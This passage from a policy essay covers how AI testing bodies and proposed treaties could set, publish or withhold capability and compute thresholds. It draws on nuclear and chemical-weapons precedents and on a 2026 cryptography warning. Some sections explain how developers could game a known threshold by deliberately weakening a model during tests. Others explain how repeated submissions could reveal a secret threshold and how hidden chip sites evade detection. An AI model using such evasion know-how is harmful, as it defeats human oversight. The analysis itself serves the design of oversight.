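| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Belfield's international agency | No fixed ban | 10^26 FLOP |

The limit in the strictest proposed ban is a thousand times lower than in the most lenient. No published test shows where danger begins, so much of the gap probably comes from how each group weighs the danger of setting the limit too high against the drawbacks of setting it too low.

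The proposals also differ in how test results would affect the thresholds. The MIRI draft has a procedure for revising them but no formula, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends using capability tests to adjust them. Belfield expects his threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. His five phases for building the agency start with evaluations by national institutes, but none includes a procedure for revising the threshold in response to the results. The four proposals without thresholds concentrate on verification.

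A lower limit is also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 100 chips would take about four months, and 10,000 just over a day. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find a site with 10,000 chips, but a site with 100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. A ban at 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce, because even 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach that limit.

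The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government that hid a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips. The MIRI draft therefore requires members to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and relies heavily on whistleblowers and national intelligence.

Belfield and the MIRI team also disagree about who should belong. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely, partly because the United States and its allies fear Chinese espionage. Such an agency could share test results more freely. He expects governments to share them at least confidentially with partners, and probably publicly with some redactions. But the agency could not assure its members about the models of China, the country that worries them most. The MIRI draft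 puts China on the council, which makes that assurance possible but gives America's main rival access to the evidence.

### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is one of the most common models for an AI enforcement body, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Its standard agreement with member states requires the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The IAEA may publish summarised information about a country's nuclear material only if its Board of Governors decides to and the countries directly concerned agree.

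Every year the IAEA publishes its overall conclusions, such as whether declared nuclear material in a group of countries remained in peaceful use. It sends the detailed Safeguards Implementation Report to member governments instead of publishing it. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* records that the IAEA's Board considered the report for 2025 in June 2026.

The IAEA gives more detail when it doubts a country's compliance. *GOV/2025/25, NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA's Board had requested, named three undeclared locations and concluded that they had been part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Outside archives have since posted the report. A year later, the agency sent *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) to the UN Security Council as well as the Board. The IAEA needs to share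 such evidence because it relies on governments to act. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that export controls, for example, belong to states, not the agency.

Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA to show that a duty of confidentiality need not prevent detailed public reporting. The point is fair, but a report on undeclared nuclear material can name a site and describe traces of uranium without explaining how to build a bomb, whereas a report on a forbidden AI model might have to describe the method that made it powerful, which may be what a rival lacks.

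The comparison also fails because model weights are easy to copy. Inspectors can find that stolen uranium is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows no loss.

The IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. It has not had to rank the best weapons of rival powers. An AI testing body would examine the leading states' most advanced models, which those states are likely to guard most closely.

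Belfield's defence of the nuclear analogy works better for monitoring compute than for testing capabilities. He accepts that a trained model is intangible but argues that inspectors can monitor the expensive equipment and large amounts of energy needed to train one, much as they monitor uranium enrichment. This supports an agency that enforces a compute threshold. The argument does not extend to the tests used to set that threshold, because their results depend on the testers' skill.

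Even measuring compute needs technology that is not ready. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals meant to make interference visible. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI hardware, but finds that some of the tools a treaty would need most, such as counters built into chips, are among the least developed. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years.

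### The chemical-weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. Member states can designate information about themselves as confidential, but they routinely receive the data they need to be assured that the others are complying. The organisation that runs the treaty may publish general information about how the treaty is working. It can release other information if the state concerned consents, or through procedures that limit release to what is needed to carry out the treaty. A commission hears disputes in which a state accuses the organisation of breaching confidentiality.

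The treaty also lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspected state can protect its secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers, and limiting the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. Inspectors can then check for those chemicals without learning what else the factory makes.

A yes-or-no answer would suit an AI body too, because it could report that a model had crossed a danger threshold without giving the score. But chemists can test for substances on an agreed list, and there is no such list of dangerous AI abilities. A "no" may also only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Logging off the computers would also defeat an AI inspection, because they hold the model being inspected.

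The MIRI draft borrows the challenge inspection from the chemical-weapons treaty but makes it easier to block. Under the treaty, three-quarters of the executive council must vote against an inspection to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, the whole council must agree before an inspection can take place, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site.

### An illustrative division of information

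The table illustrates one way an AI testing body could limit what rivals learn about each other. It does not come from any of the proposals.

| Information | Testers | Member governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, training code and data | Supervised use on site, without copies | No access through the body | Nothing |
| Scores | Exact scores for all models | Exact scores for their own models, and only "below", "near" or "above" the danger score for others | Number of models in each group |
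| Transcripts | All | Those of their own models, without dangerous details | Subjects tested |
| Reasons for an unusually high score | A few named specialists | Only the government of the country that trained the model | Nothing |
| Working hours, attempts and computing budget for each model | All | All | Averages |
| Proposed threshold | Full calculation | Proposed number, safety margin and range of error | Adopted number and each vote |

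If the danger score were 70%, the models that scored 30% and 50% would both count as "below", so neither government would learn of the gap. If one model later reached 65%, the other government would see it move to "near" and learn that its rival was ahead. Members cannot be warned before a model crosses the danger score without some disclosure of this kind.

Suppose country A's model is rated "near" and country B's "below", and A suspects the testers of trying harder on its model. A can read its own transcripts and compare the effort spent on each model. If the testers spent 300 hours on A's model and 100 on B's, A has a reasonable complaint. Even if they spent 200 hours on each, A might suspect that they assigned their best people to its model.

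A second team could repeat both tests and report only whether the two classifications were correct. A and B would each choose one member, and a country both accept would choose the third. A would have to trust its own nominee, and B would have to accept that A's nominee might pass B's secrets to A. A secure enclave that released only the classifications could reduce that risk, but it would not settle A's doubts about elicitation.

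The MIRI draft would treat complaints from China and the United States differently from those of other countries. Either power could examine all the evidence and veto a new threshold, while any other country would have only a summary. The draft's dispute procedure is mainly for complaints against other members, and unresolved ones go to the council, which also appoints the head of the technical body. A country that suspected the body of favouring the two powers would have little reason to trust the outcome.

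Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows how hard it is to settle such suspicions. Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, shortly after the IAEA's report on the three locations. Iranian officials accused the agency of bias, and Iran passed a law restricting its cooperation. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) called the law's conditions "undue." The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but had not resumed full inspections.

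In a resolution that month, the IAEA (2025) Board praised the agency's work as "professional, independent and impartial". France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States used almost the same words in June 2026, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Praise from a country that has just bombed Iran's facilities is unlikely to reassure Iran, though it may be accurate.

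A government asked to disclose its data centres would probably think of the attacks, although the order of events does not show that the report led to them. The MIRI draft would require members to register where their large chip clusters are, share the register with the United States and China, and allow military action against AI hardware as a last resort. A country that feared such an attack might have reason to hide some of its chips even if it had no plans to break the training limit.

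## What to publish, what to withhold and when to release more

The arrangements in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and California and the MIRI draft treaty each release some information and withhold the rest. The table compares who sees the model's identity, the test tasks, the threshold, the result and the decision under each.

| Arrangement | Model's identity | Test tasks | Threshold | Result | Decision |
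|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US classified cyber test | Officials and trusted partners, with no public list | People with clearance | People with clearance | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | Officials, the developer and trusted partners |
| CAISI | The public, but only in a few reports | CAISI, with outlines in those reports | No legal threshold | Officials, and the public for a few models | CAISI makes no binding decision |
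| UK AISI | The public, when a report names the model | The institute, with public outlines | No legal threshold | The public, for selected models | The developer decides on release |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, and the public through a required list | Whoever runs the test: the developer, or the AI Office and its experts | Public, 10^25 FLOP | The AI Office, with limited public summaries | The AI Office and the developer; the list need not give reasons |
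| California's SB 53 | The public, once the developer releases the model | The developer and any outside evaluators | Public, 10^26 FLOP | The public in summary after release; a state office in summary for internal use | The law applies automatically |
| MIRI draft treaty | The technical body, the United States and China | The technical body, the United States and China | In the treaty, 10^24 FLOP | The United States and China, with optional summaries for other members | American and Chinese inspectors approve or refuse monitored runs |

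All six withhold at least some test tasks from the public. They differ most on whether the threshold is public. The public thresholds are all based on training compute, while the only official capability threshold, the NSA's, is classified. This makes some sense, because a compute figure reveals almost nothing about the tests, whereas a developer that knows the required score can aim just below it.

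No arrangement gives the public both an official threshold and independent test results to judge it by. The EU publishes its threshold but receives most of the evidence in confidence. California comes closer, but developers write the public summaries themselves. UK AISI publishes independent results, but no legal threshold depends on them. Some bodies release only totals or overall conclusions. California will do this in its anonymised incident reports, and the IAEA does it in its yearly findings.

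### Reasons to withhold

The risk of misuse is the most serious reason for secrecy. It applies to the test tasks and to any part of the results that describes a working method, such as the transcript of a successful attack. A score alone is much less useful to an attacker, though it may help a thief choose which model's weights to steal. Publishing the threshold is safer still, because knowing that a rule applies at 70% on an unseen test does not help anyone break into a network. Announcing a decision to restrict a model usually doesn't help attackers either.

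The risk of gaming justifies hiding the tasks and, to a lesser extent, the threshold. Schools can tell candidates the pass mark for an exam because candidates want to score well, but a developer may want its model to fall short. Failing an unseen test on purpose is easier than passing one. A developer that knew the threshold was 70% could weaken its model's hacking skills until its own tests suggested a score of 65%, then restore them after the government had finished testing. Testers can look for hidden skills by fine-tuning the model, but only if the developer gives them that access.

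Trade secrecy covers the model, including its identity before launch, and any results that would reveal how it works. It rarely covers the threshold or the government's test tasks, because the developer doesn't own either.

The fear that developers will stop giving access to their models is a reason to withhold the result and the decision, since either could embarrass a developer. It applies only where testing is voluntary. The British experience gives it limited support, because OpenAI kept cooperating after UK AISI published awkward findings about its models. Fear of losing access is a poor reason to hide the threshold, since secret rules may also discourage companies from volunteering.

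None of these four reasons covers ordinary procedure, which the American government nevertheless withheld along with the rest of its framework.

### Reasons to publish

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. To do this, they need the results and a description of the method. They also need to know the threshold to judge whether it is set at the right level, but they can often do without the exact tasks.

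A finished study that NIST never released shows how secrecy can keep useful findings from the public. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise that NIST organised with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, and that some categories in NIST's testing framework were too vague to be useful. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. The risk of misuse might have justified removing the working attacks from the report, but NIST could have published the criticism of its framework without helping attackers.

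Equal treatment depends mainly on publishing the threshold and the decisions. If two models both score 68% and the government restricts only one, the restricted model's developer cannot object without knowing that the other was not restricted. The developer also needs to know the other model's score, or needs someone it trusts to have seen both scores.

For rules to be predictable, developers need to know the threshold and learn of changes to it in time to plan for them. A company planning a launch has to know whether to leave 30 days for a government review, but it does not need to see the test tasks or its competitors' results.

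There is also a democratic argument for publishing the threshold, the decisions and enough of the results to explain them. People who bear the risks of AI and live under the rules meant to reduce them should be able to judge those rules. They may reasonably let officials keep test tasks secret, as they accept secret military plans, if elected representatives supervise the work. But if the threshold were also classified and a legislature examined it in a closed session, voters couldn't tell whether their representatives had accepted a bad rule.

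These arguments conflict most over the threshold, because a precise public number makes a rule predictable but also easier to evade. A government could publish a range instead. Suppose it announces that its threshold is between 60% and 75%, and describes the ability it is worried about. A developer that expects its model to score 72% would plan for a review. A developer determined to avoid the rule would have to keep its model below 60%, and that model would be less dangerous than one kept at 69% to stay under a published threshold of 70%.

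### How decisions can reveal a secret threshold

Published decisions can reveal a secret threshold to within a few points. In a hypothetical example, four models score 62, 66, 68 and 71 on a public cyber test. The government runs a closely related secret test and designates every model that reaches a certain score. It first announces that it did not designate the models that scored 62 and 66, then that it designated the model that scored 71. If each model gets the same score on both tests, the threshold must be above 66 and no higher than 71. When the government later announces that it also designated the model that scored 68, the range narrows to above 66 and no higher than 68.

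This inference rests on several assumptions:

- The government tested all four models, so "not designated" does not simply mean that a developer never submitted one.
- It based each decision on the score alone and kept the line in the same place throughout.
- It tested the same versions that took the public test, with similar tools and computing budgets.
- The two tests measure nearly the same ability, with little random error.

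If the last assumption is only roughly true, the estimate becomes much less precise. Suppose secret scores can differ from public ones by up to three points in either direction. The model with a public score of 66 might have scored as low as 63 on the secret test, and the one with 68 might have scored as high as 71. The line could then be anywhere between 63 and 71. Further decisions, especially surprising ones, would narrow the range. If the government declined to designate a model with a public score of 70, that model's secret score would be at least 67, so the line would be above 67.

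A developer could learn more than the public about the threshold by submitting several versions of a model. Suppose it knew only that the threshold was between 62 and 71, and could produce versions with any score it wanted. Each submission near the middle of the remaining range would halve that range, so three would narrow it from nine points to just over one. Developers can't control scores that precisely in practice, but a government that answers every request still gives frequent applicants an advantage.

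Delaying the announcements would protect the threshold only if officials moved it in the meantime. After a year, readers could make the same calculation, but they would learn only where the threshold had been a year earlier. Customers might also work out the decisions sooner if designated models went to a few trusted partners before general release.

Announcing the decisions as a group may not help either. Suppose officials say they designated two of the four models, without saying which. Readers who know which four models the government tested would assume it designated the two with the highest scores, and would again put the line between 66 and 68. If officials said only that they had designated between one and three of the four, those readers could place the line only between 62 and 71. Officials would hide more by also concealing which models they tested.

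The same measures make favouritism harder to detect. If officials named each model, outsiders could ask why one that scored 75 was not designated, but they could not spot such a case from a quarterly total. A secret threshold also tends to leak first to large developers and skilled analysts, which is a reason to publish an approximate one.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Three American agencies issued a warning about cryptography on 2 December 2026 but withheld the finding and the names of the affected systems. They recommended moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. An American official also declined to name the AI companies that had disclosed the weaknesses, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in Hindustan Times.

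The risk of misuse was a strong reason to withhold the method and the systems' names, especially since, according to The Paypers, the agencies expected criminals and foreign adversaries to gain similar AI capabilities. There was also some reason not to name the companies, because thieves might steal new code-breaking methods from the laboratories that discover them, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out.

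But operators needed practical advice, and outsiders could draw clues from it. According to Sen's *NSA says AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove many unapproved cryptographic methods, but did not say that any was broken. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are two families of methods that protect much of the internet. HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* reports that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. It also relays an NBC News report in which an unnamed source said that the findings concerned two widely used curves and did not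 affect RSA. The government had not confirmed this account, but it is consistent with Valsorda's conclusion.

Others drew different conclusions. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* linked the warning to research that Anthropic had published two days earlier, but the official in the *Journal*'s story said that the warning concerned a different discovery.

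That mistaken link could have done real harm. Anthropic's research concerned structured lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. A company that thought the NSA was warning about those standards might have delayed the upgrade the agencies wanted. The agencies could have prevented this with one sentence saying that the warning did not concern the new standards. That sentence would reveal a little by ruling something out, but far less than a list of safe systems would.

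Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported the American advice the next day. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it related to algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He gave no specifics but said that people should not worry about the security of their bank accounts and that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. A second government's agreement makes the claim somewhat more credible, but the public still had to trust officials.

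Anthropic handled its own lattice research differently, giving drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government before publishing the results in full. The cryptographers received the findings on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. A new panel of 21 researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an assessment on the same day as the papers. The panel estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Three researchers who had independently reviewed the work told NPR that the attack was completely impractical (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*,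 2026).

Even this short period of secrecy caused alarm. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website, which did not mention any particular discovery. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and some readers guessed that Anthropic was about to announce a major break. After publication, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and why it had been left to people like him to reassure the public that the result did not affect cryptocurrencies, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

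Anthropic could publish with less risk than the NSA because its attack did not threaten any system in use, so its example does not show that the NSA should have released its finding. But it suggests that anyone who shares a secret with reviewers should have a short public statement ready in case rumours start.

### When details follow a fix

Security researchers have long faced a similar problem with software flaws, and many follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the developers privately, and the developers check it and release a fix before the details become public. In October 2026, for example, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software behind Bitcoin. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Bitcoin Core's developers verified the bug and released patches before disclosing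 it.

The practice transfers well to weaknesses in a model's safeguards. If government testers find a prompt that gets around a filter, the developer can change the filter, and the testers can then publish the method and the name of the model. A developer that knows publication will follow also has an incentive to act quickly.

A dangerous capability is harder to fix. Nobody can issue a patch that makes every hospital network resistant to a capable model, and once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot take the capability back. The cryptography findings fall between these cases, since replacements exist but thousands of organisations have to install them. Britain aims to move its highest-priority services to them by 2031 and finish by 2035. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, and an upgrade cannot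 protect messages they have already copied.

Coordinated disclosure also works partly because the person who finds a flaw can publish without the developer's permission, which is why researchers often set a deadline. A government tester bound by contract or classification cannot threaten to publish, so the deadline has to be in the agreement before the test.

Publishing early can be better when a product is not yet in wide use. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and said the findings affected no production system. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day, according to Coin Insider's account of the review group. Waiting for a repair would have left other researchers studying a weak design.

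### Release conditions and how they fail

A release condition is a stated event or date after which withheld information may be published. Without one, the information stays secret until officials decide to release it, and they may never find a convenient time.

A fixed date is the simplest condition, and nobody has to interpret it. Suppose an agreement requires a government to publish a model's cyber score six months after the test. That may be too early if the companies at risk need a year to improve their defences. It may also be too late to be useful, since developers now replace leading models within months. A fixed date works better for publishing the model's identity and the decision than for publishing a working attack, because the attack's danger does not decline on a schedule.

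Under a second kind of condition, officials publish once a mitigation is in place. This ties publication closely to the risk of misuse, but somebody has to decide how much protection is enough. If officials wait for every organisation to finish its post-quantum upgrade, the slowest one could keep the cryptography findings secret until 2035 or later. If they publish when 90% have upgraded, the remaining 10% might include hospitals and small water companies that cannot easily defend themselves. Officials also have an excuse to delay if they can redefine what counts as a mitigation.

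Secrecy protects less once a capability is widely available. After Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, completed UK AISI's simulated network attack, there was little reason to hide that AI could do this. But officials have to keep testing other developers' models to know when a capability has become widely available, and a foreign state could develop it in secret. Defenders also need a warning before attackers everywhere have the capability. Wide availability is therefore a better condition for releasing detailed results than for issuing the first warning, and a bad one for releasing test tasks, which can still be useful for measuring later models.

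An incident can also trigger publication. If a model attacks a real company, the public has a strong interest in knowing whether government testers had seen signs of the danger. But publication would then come too late for the victims. It may be unclear which model caused the damage, and officials who missed a warning would have a reason not to classify the event as an incident. A criminal investigation could delay the release further. An incident should therefore bring forward a publication date that has already been set, so that the information is released even if no incident occurs.

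An independent reviewer can weigh circumstances that no rule anticipated. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members serve independently of their employers, is a partial model. It only advises on how to disclose a break, whereas a reviewer of classified tests would need legal access to the evidence and the power to order its release. Reviewers may also favour secrecy, because people would blame them for an attack that followed publication but would probably never learn of an error they had helped to hide. Careful review also takes time. According to Coin Insider, Claude took about a week to develop an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a common encryption method, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to gain confidence that it was correct.

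Combining conditions would offset some of these faults. A contract might require testers to publish a model's score 90 days after the model's public release. An independent reviewer could extend that period by 90 days at a time, but would have to give written reasons and publish the number of extensions. If publication were dangerous only because of one unrepaired flaw, the testers could leave out that part and publish the rest on time. The government would then have to justify continued secrecy every 90 days.

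### Different information for different audiences

The public and trusted actors can receive different amounts of information. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to be transparent with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments. Belfield examines what that promise could mean for a large training run in his paper on information sharing before and during training.

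His proposal for computer security is the clearest example. A company would tell the public whether its security was good enough to meet its commitments. It would tell only its government which of five security levels it had reached and what protections it used, because publishing those details might help an intruder. He treats the location of a data centre similarly, but doubts that secrecy always achieves much, because a large site and its power supply are often visible in satellite images.

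It is harder to decide whether to publish commercial information, such as the expected dates of a training run. Those dates could help testing institutes plan their work and help schools and employment services prepare for a new model, but they could also help a competitor time its own launch. Belfield describes similar trade-offs for training compute, training data and expected capability. He says the benefits and drawbacks must be weighed, but not who should weigh them or which should prevail in a close case. A company that decided for itself would have an incentive to give its own secrets more weight.

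Belfield also suggests that, before training a model, companies announce which groups will evaluate it, what support those groups will have and how many weeks they will get. The public could later check whether the company had kept its word. The announcement would reveal almost nothing about the model's design, and would make it harder for a company to present a hurried test as a thorough one.

His paper concerns information from before a model exists, but governments could also share different test results with different audiences. The public might learn that a model can attack weakly defended networks, while power companies learn which kinds of equipment are at risk and the developer receives full transcripts. Something like this happened when Cloudflare received a briefing on the cryptography findings and the public did not. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade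 as cybersecurity fears mount* lists Cloudflare among eight technology companies that backed the government's advice in a joint statement.

Early briefings help the companies that repair systems used by millions of people. They also give those companies an advantage over competitors, and possibly information that could move financial markets. A government could reduce the unfairness by publishing its criteria for choosing whom to brief and a date by which everyone else would receive the same practical advice. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and an attacker may need only a small part of the information.

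### Auditors who see the evidence and publish conclusions

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine AI companies' confidential records and models and then publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. The public would get a summary or redacted report. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full version. Especially sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only a few members of the audit team would see it under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

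A published conclusion is useful only if readers know how much checking supports it. The proposal therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out materially significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they equate with the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a favourable audit would leave some possibility that the company had misled its auditors.

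Each conclusion would also state its assumptions, and the auditors would withdraw it automatically if an important one stopped being true. Suppose auditors find that a model cannot break into a defended network with a budget of $200 per attempt. If the developer then adds tools that make each attempt much cheaper, the finding should lapse until somebody repeats the test. Governments could attach similar conditions to their own public summaries, which people might otherwise keep citing after a model has changed.

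Auditors can have conflicts of interest, particularly if the companies they examine choose and pay them. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting their new job. A separate non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit public companies. These protections would help, but probably few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those people have worked for the developers.

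Brundage and colleagues designed their system to check companies, but a similar one could check a government's testing. Auditors with clearance could compare every score on the NSA's test with the decision that followed. They might report that 11 of 12 decisions followed the written threshold. The public would learn whether officials were treating developers equally, without seeing the tasks, the scores or the threshold. The auditors could also check whether testers had put similar effort into testing each model.

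Such a report would do less to make the rules predictable, since developers would still not know the threshold. Auditors who checked only whether the NSA applied its threshold consistently would also miss one that was set far too high. They would have to examine the reasons for the number as well, and the public would need to know whether they had.
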